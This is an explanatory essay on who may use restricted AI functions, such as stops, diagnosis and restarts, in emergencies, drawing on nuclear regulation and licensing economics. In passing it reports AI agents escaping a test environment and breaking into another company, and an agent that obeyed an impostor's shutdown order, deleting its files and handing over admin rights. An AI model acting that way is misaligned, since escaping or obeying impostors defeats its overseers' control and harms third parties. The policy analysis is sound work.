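# Certified Operators or Available Experts: Who May Use Restricted AI Functions in an Emergency

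## Who may operate a high-risk AI system in an emergency

Organisations that build or run powerful AI systems usually reserve some functions for approved people. A hospital may let only trained staff override a diagnostic system, and a software company may let only vetted security researchers use a model that finds weaknesses in other people's code. This normally causes few problems, because an approved person is at work or will be the next day. In an emergency, the intended operator may be out of reach or still waiting for approval, while someone from another profession who understands the problem is present. The organisation then has to decide whether to give that person access, to which functions, and on what terms. Nuclear regulators, airlines and hospitals faced this decision long before AI companies did.

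The phrase *high-risk AI system* comes from the EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 regulation, which applies it to AI in listed uses such as recruitment and the supply of water or electricity. Here it covers any AI system whose failure or misuse could seriously hurt people, including large general-purpose models. Article 14 of the Act, as quoted in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), requires that a human overseer be able either to intervene in the system's operation or to interrupt it, with a stop button or something similar, so that it comes "to a halt in a safe state". The Act is less clear about who this overseer should be. In *The Law of Stop* (2026), the legal scholar Oren Perez reads it as requiring the provider to build the stop and the deployer to ensure that somebody oversees the system, but as setting no rule on who may order a halt, on what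 evidence or with what expertise.

### The people, the functions and the emergency

Suppose a water utility uses an AI agent, a program that acts through software tools rather than only answering questions, to set pump speeds and chlorine doses. A *certified operator* is someone who may use a particular function because a regulator, employer or provider has examined or vetted them for it. At the utility, this is the shift engineer who passed the course on the agent and has an account that can overrule it. A *cross-domain expert* has proven skill in a relevant field but lacks the credential for the function in question. Examples are a chemist from the public health laboratory who can see from the readings that the dose is wrong, and a security analyst who has spent ten years working on malicious software but has no experience with waterworks.

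A *restricted function* is one that only approved people may use. The term has two meanings, the first of which is a command over an AI system. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Ted Lieu introduced in July, has a fairly full list of such commands: halt the model's computation, slow it down, switch off one of the model's capabilities, suspend an account, move whatever depends on the model to a backup or an earlier version, or shut the model down.

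A restricted function can also be a capability that the system offers, such as analysing malicious code. *Safeguards* are the trained refusals and automatic filters that block certain requests, and a *verified access programme* relaxes them for users whose identity and purpose the provider has checked. Perez recounts that Anthropic released one model in two forms in June 2026. Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, went to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers. The public got Claude Fable 5, in which automatic filters passed requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* reported that when Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, investigated a break-in in July 2026, safeguards blocked its forensic work.

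Commands and capabilities put different people at risk. If the chemist gives the dosing agent a bad command, the utility and its customers suffer, but the utility can withdraw the command. If the analyst misuses a code-analysis capability, nobody can take back what the analyst has learned, and the victims may be strangers on another continent.

Most definitions of an AI emergency depend on the size of the harm. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes something like a major natural disaster, with at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage. Lieu's bill sets a lower threshold of ten deaths or $100 million in damage from conduct that nobody intended. It also covers some events without casualties, such as a system sabotaging a lawful instruction to shut it down. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and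 Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of human control over an AI should trigger an emergency response. Legislators have also set deadlines for companies to inform the authorities, such as California's 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but these don't determine who may operate the system in the meantime.

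The time available is a better guide to access than the size of the emergency, partly because the number of deaths is often known only afterwards. The relevant emergencies are those in which serious harm is under way or close and will arrive before anyone can find a certified operator or complete the ordinary credential check. Suppose overdosed water will reach the first houses in forty minutes and the shift engineer is two hours away. If she were at her desk, the fault would be just as dangerous, but it would raise no question about credentials.

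### Stopping, diagnosing and intervening

A *stop function* halts a system or brings it to a safe state, one in which it can remain without doing further harm. If such a state exists and the stop function reliably reaches it, a mistaken stop causes only an interruption, such as the utility having to dose by hand for an hour.

Some systems have no safe state that is easy to reach. Perez describes process plants in which the running process keeps heat, pressure and reactive material under control, so an abrupt halt can cause the very release the operator wanted to prevent. A parked oil train at Nantes, Quebec, had a similar problem on the night of 5 July 2013. Its engineer had set too few hand brakes to hold it, so it also depended on air brakes fed by a running locomotive. When that locomotive caught fire, firefighters used the emergency fuel cut-off and switched off the electrical breakers,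 as railway instructions directed. According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Railway Investigation Report R13D0054*, the railway could not reach an employee with locomotive experience and sent a track foreman. With every locomotive shut down, as the Board explains in its *Lac-Mégantic runaway train and derailment investigation summary*, the air leaked out of the brakes. Just before 1 a.m. the train rolled off towards the town of Lac-Mégantic, where the derailment and fire killed 47 people. Nobody at the scene had the background to notice that the shutdown that put out the locomotive fire had also cut off the air supply to the brakes.

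The harm from wrongly stopping an AI system depends mostly on the system and much less on who stops it. Lieu's bill reflects this in a small way by requiring the Secretary of Homeland Security, who would write the shutdown rules, to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

*Diagnosing* means finding out what is wrong by reading logs, comparing measurements or taking apart a suspicious file. If the access is read-only, a wrong diagnosis doesn't change the system, but it can cause great harm through what people then do or fail to do. Perez reports that staff at DuPont's La Porte plant in 2014 attributed high-pressure alarms to a familiar condensation problem, and a release of toxic gas killed four workers.

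Diagnosis carries another risk, even when it is correct. Whoever reads the logs may see passwords or medical records, and whoever works out how an attack functions could repeat it. This suggests that checking a person's identity and motives matters more here than checking their skill, since a dishonest analyst would keep that knowledge, whereas colleagues can ignore a poor analyst's conclusions.

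*Intervening* means altering a system while it keeps running, for example by changing its permissions, correcting the dose or loading an earlier version. *Restarting* belongs in the same category, because in both cases the system runs on the assumption that somebody has understood the fault. A mistake in either affects a live process, may spread before anyone notices, and can overwrite the evidence that would have explained the first failure. Aviation regulators treat halting and restarting very differently for this reason. They grounded the Boeing 737 MAX within days of its second crash, in 2019, before anyone had established the cause. The American regulator let it fly again only after a software change, new training and a fresh review.

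The same asymmetry appears in the rules that OpenAI published in August 2026, after its own agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Staff called in by a severe alert may end the experiment, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Bringing a model back requires a workload-specific review, limits on its network access, and monitoring. The Next Web (2026) reported in September that people still ran the shutdown process, though OpenAI wanted to fully automate it for severe cases. It would be rash to copy the 30-minute rule straight into a waterworks, where a pause could interrupt the water supply, because a laboratory that pauses an experiment loses only some computing time.

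### Four arrangements, from strict to open

An organisation that has to decide in advance who may use a function has roughly four options.

1. Certified operators only. American federal rules for chemical plants assign emergency shutdown to "qualified operators". California added something for refineries after a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond plant: any employee may recommend a shutdown, and the qualified operator in charge of the unit may order one. More people get a hearing, but the same few act. Perez has separate names for the two things, *epistemic standing* (whose knowledge counts) and *interruption authority* (who may stop what).
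2. Certified operators who may depart from procedure. The shift engineer may skip a written step or exceed a limit when the manual plainly does not fit the situation. The chemist still cannot touch the controls, though the engineer is now free to take her advice.
3. Emergency override with later review, also called break-glass access. An unapproved person gets in at once, leaves a record, and answers for it afterwards.
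4. A function open to anyone. The red button beside an escalator is the standard example.

Functions that anyone may use sometimes go unused when they are needed and are sometimes misused. In February 2026, a man caught in an escalator at a station near Boston lay there for more than twenty minutes while riders passed the marked stop button. He died ten days later. After a publicity campaign, someone stopped the same escalator within about two minutes when it trapped a second rider in July, though a single case is weak evidence that campaigns work. One British train operator counted 219 malicious uses of its passenger alarms in 2018.

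These options can also be combined. Perez explains that on current British trains, pulling the passenger alarm at a platform applies the brakes, while pulling it between stations sends a message to the driver, who decides where to stop. The utility could similarly let everyone on site use the stop function, give outside analysts an emergency override for diagnosis, and reserve restarts for certified operators. Any of these options can also be used with *pre-authorisation*, which is approval given before an emergency so that no check is needed during one. If the utility had approved the chemist last spring for one named function, she would count as a certified operator for that function today.

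### What a credential attests

Someone who grants access because of a credential may be relying on it to show four separate things: that the holder has the skill, is the person named, can be held accountable afterwards, and has authority over this particular system. On a normal day, the same person meets all four conditions, so nobody needs to distinguish them.

The most common mismatch is between skill and authority. The chemist has the skill to oversee the dosing agent but no authority over it. An engineer from a neighboring utility may have passed the same course and still lack authority in this control room. Perez gives an extreme case, a hypothetical kitchen fire in which an AI agent lets a connected oven overheat while the only person at home is a child with no account. The child has neither expertise nor permission, but would be the person best placed to act if the oven had a button.

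Authority does not guarantee good judgement either. On 27 June 2026 a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by agents under test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the on-call staff decided there was no need to stop the evaluation. The attack on Hugging Face followed in July.

An AI system that doesn't verify identity can take orders from an impostor. In a case Perez cites, a stranger changed his display name to match that of an AI agent's owner and told the agent to shut itself down. It complied, deleted its files and transferred its administrative privileges to him. Even when a provider does vet users, it may not collect the information a later rule requires. Three days after Fable 5's release, the American government barred foreign nationals from using both of Anthropic's new models. Anthropic could not sort its users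 by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone, including the vetted defenders.

A doctor or chartered engineer who is not certified to operate the system can still be held accountable, because they have a professional licence to lose. But if the function is open to everyone, it may be impossible to trace an act to anyone.

Distinguishing the four claims matters in an emergency because some take much longer to check than others. An organisation can confirm a person's identity in minutes if it has prepared a way to do so, and the system's owner can grant authority by telephone if she can be reached, but testing the person's skill takes days at least.

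### The case for each side

One argument for reserving restricted functions for certified operators is that it is hard to judge a stranger's competence in an emergency. People in a hurry for expert help are also more likely to accept an impostor or an overconfident amateur, and an attacker who knows that the rules loosen under pressure has a reason to cause an emergency. Even a real expert can make mistakes, because complicated systems have connections that only their own operators know about. A chemist, for example, cannot allow for a valve she has never heard of. Two people giving commands may undo each other's work, and the operator who arrives later may have to take over a machine whose state nobody can describe. If outsiders could reliably override the restriction, employers would also have an excuse to leave the night shift without a certified operator. Supporters of the restriction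 would instead address shortages by training more operators and approving outside experts in advance.

Supporters of giving the expert access can reply that a credential is an advance guess about who will be useful, and that this guess is weakest in emergencies, which are especially likely to be unforeseen. When the certified operator is absent, the only alternative to the expert is nobody, so comparing the expert with an ideal operator misses the point. Refusing access also allows harm to continue for people who had no part in writing the rule. Attackers do not wait for approval, so a restriction with no exceptions may bind only the defenders. A system that only one person may stop also has a single point of failure, which safety engineers would not accept in equipment such as a pump. An organisation can admit the expert and still keep control by limiting which functions are available, recording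 every command, and punishing abuse afterwards.

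## The cost of waiting weighed against the cost of error

Much of the disagreement about letting outsiders in is about amounts: how much harm a delay does, how often an outsider gets it wrong, and how many impostors use the same route. A small model puts these amounts in one currency. It compares two standing rules for a single restricted function. Under the closed rule, everyone waits for the certified operator. Under the open rule, the organisation admits a cross-domain expert who can act sooner. The symbols are:

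- h, the harm in dollars that each further hour of the emergency causes
- D_c and D_x, the hours that pass before the certified operator and the expert, respectively, can act (any wait for approval counts towards D_c)
- e_c and e_x, the probability that each of them makes a damaging error
- E, the cost of such an error
- f, the number of false or malicious claims of emergency that get through under the open rule for each genuine emergency
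- M, the cost of each of those claims

An emergency costs hD_c + e_cE under the closed rule and hD_x + e_xE + fM under the open one. The organisation should therefore admit the expert when

**h(D_c − D_x) > (e_x − e_c)E + fM**

The left side is the harm the expert prevents by acting early, and the right side is the harm from extra mistakes and impostors. If an expert tries and fails without doing damage, the utility is still waiting for the engineer, so the chance of this reduces the left side and adds nothing to the right.

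The rule itself creates the loss fM, which the organisation bears even if tonight's expert is entirely honest. A shift manager who considers only the current emergency will leave fM out and grant access too often.

Some invented figures illustrate the inequality. Suppose h is $50,000 and the expert is ready after one hour. She is 10 percentage points more likely than the certified operator to make a damaging error, which would cost $5 million. For each genuine emergency, two false claims get through, costing $500,000 each. The right side is then $500,000 for errors plus $1 million for false claims, or $1.5 million.

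If the certified operator needs 48 hours, the expert's 47-hour head start is worth $2.35 million, and opening access costs less than restricting it. If the operator needs only four hours, the head start is worth $150,000, and restriction costs far less. The two rules cost the same at 31 hours. Impostors account for two thirds of the cost of error in this example, so the expert's skill is the smaller factor.

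### Shortening the wait

The organisation can shorten D_c, the wait for a certified operator. Suppose the utility pays for a duty roster that gets a certified operator to the controls within four hours instead of 48. On the same figures, this saves $2.2 million per emergency, whereas letting an available uncertified expert use the functions saves $850,000. With one emergency every ten years, the roster is the better choice as long as it costs less than $135,000 a year. Faster certification also shortens the wait, so how long AI providers take to vet an applicant matters as much as what they ask.

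Faster certification has limits. A one-hour examination reveals less about a candidate than a month's course, so hurried certification raises e_c and may give credentials to impostors. If it is rushed enough, it is effectively the open rule with added paperwork. It must also be in place beforehand, and a utility with no roster on the night of the emergency still faces the original choice.

### Different functions, different answers

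The model produces quite different results for stopping, diagnosing and restarting. As before, the figures below are invented, the expert needs one hour, the gap in error rates is 10 percentage points, and f is 2.

| Function | h | E | M | Right side | Open if the certified operator needs more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop that reliably reaches a safe state | $50,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 | $42,000 | 1 hour 50 minutes |
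| Read-only diagnosis | $50,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $1.05 million | 22 hours |
| Changing a running system | $50,000 | $5 million | $500,000 | $1.5 million | 31 hours |
| Restart after a safe stop | $5,000 | $5 million | $500,000 | $1.5 million | 301 hours |

For the stop function, E and M are so small that even a short wait for a certified operator justifies opening it to available experts. Where a safe state is hard to reach, as in some process plants, E is in the millions and the stop function should be treated like a change to a running system.

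The table does not show that diagnosis reduces harm only if someone may act on it. Letting the chemist read the logs does not help if nobody present may touch the controls. Most of the cost of opening diagnosis comes from impostors who take away what they read. An identity check that cuts f from 2 to 0.2 would be well worth an extra hour's delay. The right side would fall to $150,000, and opening access would be justified once the certified operator needed more than five hours, rather than 22.

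Restarting is the most restricted function mainly because h has fallen by then. Once somebody has stopped the dosing agent, the utility pays only the extra cost of dosing by hand, so it can wait for the engineer. Leaving the stop function open therefore makes it easier to restrict the other functions.

### Harm that nobody can undo

So far harm has grown at a steady rate, but many emergencies have a deadline. In the waterworks example the deadline was forty minutes and the engineer was two hours away. If the chemist could act in ten minutes, a steady $50,000 an hour would put the value of her head start at about $92,000, far below $1.5 million, and she would be kept out under the model. But suppose that most of the harm comes when people drink the water, and that it amounts to $10 million. She would then prevent all of that harm, and opening access would be better by a wide margin. If she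 needed fifty minutes, she would prevent none of it. When the harm depends on a deadline, the expert's head start matters only if the deadline falls between D_x and D_c. Even a two-day head start adds nothing if the certified operator would also have met the deadline.

Irreversible harm can also appear on the right side. If an error would cost $50 million rather than $5 million, because a bad command would destroy the plant, the break-even wait rises from 31 hours to 121. If M rises to $5 million instead, because an impostor would leave with a dangerous capability that nobody can take back, the break-even wait becomes 211 hours. Irreversibility therefore doesn't favour either waiting or giving access in general. If waiting does permanent damage and the expert's mistakes are repairable, she should get access, and in the reverse case she should not. If both kinds of harm are permanent, the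 organisation must still compare probabilities, with more at stake and usually no better information.

### False emergencies

The worked example held f at 2, but f depends on how people respond to the rule. An attacker will claim an emergency when the chance of success multiplied by the gain exceeds the effort of trying plus the expected punishment. Once one attacker succeeds, others learn that the chance is good. If someone then teaches the method, trying also takes less effort. False claims become more common while genuine emergencies stay as rare as before, so f rises.

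American technology companies have faced this problem with emergency data requests, which let police obtain customer information without the usual further checks in urgent circumstances. The FBI's *Easy Access to Information for Conducting Fraudulent Emergency Data Requests* (2024) describes criminals sending such requests from hijacked government email accounts. By August 2023 someone was offering lessons for $100, and a year later a seller was offering government accounts together with guidance and stolen subpoenas. The FBI attributed an increase in fraudulent requests to this trade. It also warned that criminals use urgency to cut short the recipient's analysis. In December 2023, requests came with a statement that a person would suffer greatly or die unless the company answered immediately.

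The notice shows that attempts are rising, but it does not measure f, because it gives no count of successes and PayPal rejected one of the fake requests it describes. It also concerns customer data, not AI systems. Still, people would have the same incentive to fake an emergency if a provider relaxed a model's safeguards for anyone who claimed an urgent enough need.

Even a few false claims can make the open rule the worse choice. Suppose a provider sees one genuine emergency in five years and one false claim a month, and its reviewers wrongly accept one false claim in twenty. They would then accept three of the sixty false claims made per genuine emergency, so f is 3. In the worked example with the 48-hour wait, the open rule does more harm than good once f exceeds 3.7, so a modest increase in false claims would reverse the answer.

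Punishment is one way to keep f low. Krebs on Security, a news site on computer crime, reported in March 2023 that American prosecutors had charged two men over the hacking of a Drug Enforcement Administration portal, and that both allegedly belonged to a group specialising in fake emergency data requests. But later review mostly deters people who gave their real names, since someone using a stolen account expects the review to lead to somebody else. The FBI advises anyone who receives a suspicious request to contact the sender and the authority named in it, which lengthens D_x by perhaps a few minutes and could lower f considerably.

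Attackers also gain more from some functions than from others. Falsely obtaining a stop is of interest to saboteurs and pranksters, while falsely obtaining a model's unrestricted ability to analyse malicious code gives the attacker something to use or sell. A provider should therefore expect both f and M to be higher for capabilities than for stops.

### What economists say about licences

Economists have debated a similar trade-off in occupational licensing for decades. They distinguish a licence, which people must have to do the work, from certification. Svorny (1997) explains in *Licensing, Market Entry Regulation* that certification identifies qualified people but leaves buyers free to choose others. In these terms, the utility's rule is a licence, even if the engineer's credential is called a certificate. The open rule turns it into certification during the emergency, because the shift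 manager can still see who passed the course but may choose someone who didn't.

The standard case for licensing begins with Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970). If buyers of used cars cannot tell a good car from a bad one, they will pay only an average price, so owners of good cars withdraw them and the average quality falls. Hayne Leland argued in 1979 that this decline occurs generally in markets where sellers know the quality and buyers don't. A minimum standard, such as a licence, keeps the worst sellers out. Leland found that this raises welfare in a number of cases, though it is not in general the ideal remedy. He also found that a profession that sets its own standard will probably set it too high. Metzger, in a working paper for the U.S. Federal Trade Commission, confirmed that the problem is general but concluded that the problem alone does not justify licensing, because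 a standard may or may not help.

Buyers have particular trouble judging competence in an emergency. The shift manager has minutes to decide whether a stranger with no reputation there understands chlorine dosing. *The Costs and Benefits of Occupational Regulation* (Cox and Foster, 1990), another FTC study, cites people needing emergency health care as an example of those who may benefit from licensing. It also reports that licensing frequently raises prices and that many restrictions don't appear to improve quality.

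The main objection to licensing is that it restricts supply. In *Regulation of Charlatans in High‐Skill Professions*, Berk and van Binsbergen (2022) modelled a market in which skill is scarce and some sellers are charlatans, who offer a service they cannot deliver. Buyers know this and pay less. When a regulator removes the charlatans, the price rises to match the better average quality, which alone would leave buyers no worse off. But having fewer sellers also reduces competition, so the price rises further and buyers lose. Berk and van Binsbergen's 2019 manuscript notes the crucial difference from Leland's model, in which higher prices draw in more high-quality supply.

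Nobody can train a new operator during an emergency, so the assumption of fixed supply fits better than Leland's. The rest of the argument fits badly because it depends on buyers getting a discount for the risk of hiring a charlatan, and the households downstream of the waterworks get no such discount if the chemist might be one. Svorny lists protecting such third parties among the traditional arguments for licensing.

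In the model's terms, Leland argues that a licence lowers e_c, and the objection is that it lengthens D_c. There is evidence for both effects. Kleiner and Soltas (2022), in *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, compared occupations that some states license and others don't, such as dental assistants, who need a licence in Minnesota but not in Wisconsin. Licensing an occupation raised wages by 15 percent and cut employment by 29 percent. They estimated that workers and consumers together suffered a net loss of about 12 percent of the value they get from the occupation. Their main results don't cover occupations that every state licenses, such as medicine, but an extrapolation suggested that licensing does more good than harm for those occupations. They also assumed that bad work hurts only the buyer, the assumption most likely to be false in an AI emergency.

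Scarcity can last for decades even where some licensing is plainly sensible. Conversable Economist's *Occupational Licensing US and International* (2026) quotes figures from the economists Joshua Gottlieb and Sean Nicholson showing that the United States has 2.7 practising physicians per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.8 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The same figures show that US medical schools had 2.3 applicants for every place in 2025.

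By contrast, *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) used the staggered introduction of American midwifery laws between 1900 and 1940 and found that requiring a licence reduced maternal deaths by 7 to 8 percent. This is the most relevant of these results for safety-critical work, but it averages over all births under the laws and doesn't isolate those where no licensed midwife could have arrived in time.

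Svorny also notes that strict licensing can lower the average quality of the service people get, by driving them to do the job themselves or use the black market. At the utility, the equivalent is a colleague who logs in with the engineer's password. The closed rule then leads to an untrained operator using the system and a false record of who acted.

### Using the rule when nobody knows the numbers

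The inequality is hard to use because nobody on the night shift knows what values to put in it. If h could be anything from $10,000 to $200,000 an hour, the break-even wait in the worked example could be anything from 151 hours down to 8.5. The person asking for access may also be the one estimating the harm, and has a reason to estimate high. Certified people misjudge the harm too, as OpenAI's on-call staff apparently did in June 2026 when they let the evaluation continue. Experiments with untrained people can give a rough range for e_x on simple tasks, but can hardly do so for a fault no one has seen before.

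Errors may also be correlated. If the chemist and the engineer read the same faulty sensor, both will get the dose wrong. Such shared errors narrow the gap e_x − e_c, which favours giving the chemist access, but they also make her much less useful as a check on him. Two people who each err one time in ten will both be wrong one time in a hundred if their errors are independent, and one time in ten if they always err together.

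Correlation matters more across sites. A flaw in a widely used dosing agent could cause emergencies at a hundred utilities on the same day, when the few certified operators are all busy and D_c is long everywhere. If the stand-in experts all follow the same bad advice, the average number of errors may be no higher than usual, but the errors happen at once and overwhelm whoever has to fix them.

The relevant e_x is the error rate of everyone who steps forward as an expert, including people who are honestly wrong about what they know. Suppose the certified operator errs 5 percent of the time and a real expert 15 percent, as in the worked example. If one volunteer in four has misjudged her own competence and errs 60 percent of the time, the average for volunteers is about 26 percent, and the break-even wait rises from 31 hours to about 42. An identity check does not catch such a person, and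 the threat of punishment does not deter her, because she believes she is right. The danger is probably greatest when her field is close to the one needed, because she knows enough to sound fluent and a hurried manager can't tell that she isn't an expert.

These objections seriously weaken the case for calculating the inequality during an emergency, but they matter less when it is used beforehand to write rules for each class of function. In the table, the wait that would justify opening the restart is more than a hundred times as long as the wait that would justify opening the stop that reaches a safe state. Even if the estimates were wrong by a factor of five, the organisation would still restrict the restart much more tightly. Diagnosis and changes to a running system fall in between, and there the answer does depend on the numbers. For these, the rule needs a trigger that people can observe,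 such as the failure of every certified operator to answer the utility's own call within fifteen minutes. This trigger is also harder to fake than a claim about how many people are about to be hurt, though an attacker who can block the phones could still produce it.

Advance rules can put a function in the wrong class. A rule that opened every function labelled "stop" would have let the firefighters in the Lac-Mégantic case shut down the locomotive, as they did. Someone who knows the particular system has to classify each function, and that will usually be a certified operator. Leland's warning about professions that set their own standards applies here, since operators who classify the functions alone may well label too many as dangerous.

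## Emergency rules in nuclear power, aviation and medicine

American regulators in nuclear power, aviation and medicine have decided which restrictions to relax in an emergency. There are at least three kinds. Relaxing procedure would let the water utility's shift engineer exceed a dosing limit in the manual. Relaxing the limits on where a licence is valid would let an engineer licensed in the next state take over. Only waiving the need for a licence at all would let the chemist operate the controls. The nuclear rules fit the common view that emergencies relax procedure more readily than credentials. The aviation rules fit it with exceptions, and parts of medicine contradict it.

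### Who may touch a reactor's controls

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses both the company that runs an American nuclear plant and each of the plant's operators. Senior operators hold a higher grade of licence, which lets them direct the others. According to *Conditions of licenses*, a page of eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, an operator's licence is valid only for the plant and the controls it names, and the holder cannot transfer it. A senior operator licensed only for one plant therefore has no right to operate another's controls.

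Under section 50.54 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2016), a nuclear plant's licence forbids the company to let anyone except a licensed operator manipulate the controls, meaning the equipment that directly changes the reactor's power. The rule makes exceptions for trainees and for people who load or unload fuel, both of whom work in the presence of someone with a licence, but not for emergencies.

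The section is less strict about other equipment that may affect the reactor's power, which anyone may operate with the knowledge and consent of the licensed operator at the controls. A similar arrangement at the waterworks would let the chemist turn a valve, but only if the engineer is there to watch the readings and is free to refuse.

The NRC deals with that problem by making companies pay to keep licensed operators on site. A plant with one running reactor needs at least two senior operators and two operators on every shift. One senior operator must be in the control room at all times, with another licensed person at the controls. Plants' licences typically let a crew run short for up to two hours if somebody is unexpectedly absent, as long as the company starts looking for a replacement immediately. These rules bring D_c, the wait for a certified operator in the earlier inequality, close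 to zero. An expert's head start is therefore worth almost nothing, and a strict reservation gives up little.

Extra rules apply to restarting a reactor. A senior operator must be at the plant during recovery from an unplanned shutdown. At plants that use the newer earthquake standards, the company must shut down after a strong enough earthquake. Before it resumes operation, it must show the NRC that the features needed for safe operation have suffered no functional damage.

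### Departing from the licence

Until 1983, a company had no legal way to depart from its nuclear plant's licence in an emergency. The NRC (1982) proposed to change this after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a plant in Pennsylvania where part of a reactor core melted. During that accident, the crew needed to isolate tanks of emergency cooling water to keep nitrogen in them from entering the core. Nobody had foreseen this situation when writing the plant's technical specifications, the detailed operating limits and procedures attached to its licence. The specifications prohibited isolating the tanks while the reactor's cooling system was still at substantial pressure.

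The NRC gave other reasons why a crew might have to break a rule. Several failures at once could make two emergency procedures conflict, or an accident could unfold differently from what the procedure's author had imagined. A routine equipment test could also fall due during an emergency, distracting the crew or taking a machine they needed out of service. Companies were also reluctant to act against their licences.

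The resulting rule, paragraph (x) of section 50.54, lets the company take reasonable action that departs from a licence condition or technical specification if public health and safety immediately require it and no compliant action that would protect people equally well is immediately apparent. Under paragraph (y), a licensed senior operator must approve the action beforehand, "as a minimum". If there is time to ask the NRC to amend the licence, the company is supposed to do that instead.

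The NRC expected companies to use this power rarely and planned to review each use carefully. It would punish a company only for a decision that was unreasonable in the circumstances, not for one it merely disagreed with. This standard is sensible for people acting on bad information, but vague. The Commission admitted that its proposal gave companies little guidance on recognising a suitable emergency and gave NRC staff no standards for deciding when to punish, and it asked for comments on both.

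The choice of approver is especially relevant to outside experts. A review group set up after Three Mile Island had wanted the most senior people available from both the company and the NRC to agree to any departure. The Commission rejected this for NRC staff, partly because waiting for them would amount to a licence amendment and partly because responsibility for safety would shift from the company to the regulator. It added that the NRC staff on site might be unqualified to agree to the company's action. Despite their official authority, they may have known too little about what the crew was about to do. Commissioner Victor Gilinsky similarly wanted to reserve the decision for senior operators because, as he understood it, ordinary operators were not trained or examined on why the technical specifications mattered.

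However, a higher-ranking manager does not need this qualification. NRC's draft notice *Clarified Requirements When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* (2008) explains that the senior operator is the lowest-ranking person who may approve a departure. If someone higher in the company's chain of command is available, that person makes the decision and needs neither a senior operator's licence nor the agreement of anyone who has one. The NRC issued the final notice on 29 October 2008, according to NRC's *Regulatory Issue Summaries* (2008). On the draft's reading, a manager with no operator's licence can approve breaking a technical specification, but an engineer from outside the company cannot, even if the engineer is better informed.

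A literal reading of section 50.54 goes further. The section makes its own paragraphs conditions of every power reactor's licence, including the one that reserves the controls for licensed operators. Since paragraph (x) allows departures from "a license condition", a senior operator could arguably let an unlicensed expert operate the controls if nothing else would protect the public.

This reading is weak support for an emergency plan. The NRC's examples from 1982 all concern procedures, limits and tests, and none involves an unlicensed person at the controls. Paragraph (x) excuses the company from the terms of the plant's licence but doesn't mention Part 55, the separate rules that require individuals to hold a licence to operate a reactor. A lawyer might use this reading to defend a crew afterwards, but a company could hardly train its staff to rely on it.

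Section 50.54 also lets the company depart from its licence in a national security emergency, when the national command authority, acting through the NRC, has designated an objective that immediately requires it. Such a departure needs a government order instead of the senior operator's approval, which paragraph (y) requires only for departures that protect public health and safety.

### The engineer who advises the crew

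The operators at Three Mile Island had the required licences but misunderstood what was happening in their reactor. They cut back the emergency cooling water because an instrument made the system appear too full. The NRC responded by requiring a *shift technical advisor*, someone with a degree in engineering or science (or equivalent education) and training in how the plant behaves in accidents. The advisor is available on every shift to help the supervisor work out what is happening.

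An advisor without an operator's licence cannot work the controls. In Perez's terms, the advisor has epistemic standing without interruption authority. This arrangement avoids much of the danger of admitting a stranger, because the company has already checked the advisor's education and the advisor knows the plant. But a supervisor who is sure of a wrong diagnosis may ignore good advice, and an advisor is little use if no licensed person is there to act on it.

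In 1985 the NRC let plants have a senior operator with the necessary education also serve as the advisor, and said it preferred this arrangement. The combined post gives the person with the knowledge the authority to act, but it removes a second opinion, since one person cannot easily take part in a decision and stand back from it at the same time. The utility would face the same trade-off if it sent the chemist on the course for the dosing agent. She could take over when the engineer was away, but nobody would check her work on a night when she filled both roles.

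### What Part 53 changes

The biggest recent change to operator licensing concerns reactor design and has little to do with emergencies. Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026) reported in March that the NRC had finished a new set of rules for advanced reactors, more than a year before its legal deadline. The NRC published Part 53 on 30 March, effective 29 April, according to American Action Forum's *New NRC Nuclear Reactor Licensing Rule* (2026). Part 53 is optional, and companies can still apply under the older Parts 50 and 52, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026).

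Part 53 divides nuclear plants by whether their safety depends on people. The law firm Perkins Coie describes a "self-reliant-mitigation" plant as one whose design meets the safety criteria without relying on human action to limit an accident. These plants have *generally licensed reactor operators* instead of individually licensed ones. Under the older system, NRC regional offices issue and renew personal licences (eCFR, Part 55). The new general licence goes automatically to anyone whose job at such a plant may involve working the controls and who observes the conditions (eCFR, *Generally licensed reactor operators*).

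The licence is valid only where the operator is employed, and the NRC can suspend it for an individual who breaks the rules or endangers the plant. The company must also run its own training, proficiency and examination programmes, and its examination replaces the regulator's. According to the text on CustomsMobile, a website that reprints federal regulations, anyone who does not comply with these programmes is not qualified for a job at the controls. A company therefore could not hire an expert during an emergency and put them straight to work there.

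Part 53 keeps the old emergency rule almost word for word. Under eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements* (text as of July 2026), a company may depart from its plant's licence in an emergency if a senior operator approves first. At a self-reliant plant, a generally licensed operator may approve instead. The person who decides to break a technical specification may therefore be someone the NRC has never individually examined.

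The new rule loosens other restrictions too. The old rule requires a licensed operator's consent before anyone operates equipment that may affect the reactor's power, while the new one requires only that a licensed person is monitoring the plant. During *load following*, in which a reactor varies its output to match demand for electricity, the plant must be able to refuse an unsafe demand immediately, but the new rule lets an automated control system do this instead of a licensed operator.

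A design that limits accidents by itself reduces E, the harm from an error, in the inequality. The NRC has responded by relaxing its credential requirements. This argument holds only if the company has shown that the design works, which is harder to do for an AI agent whose behaviour its developer cannot fully predict. Part 53 is also too new to have been tested by an operating record.

### Pilots and passengers

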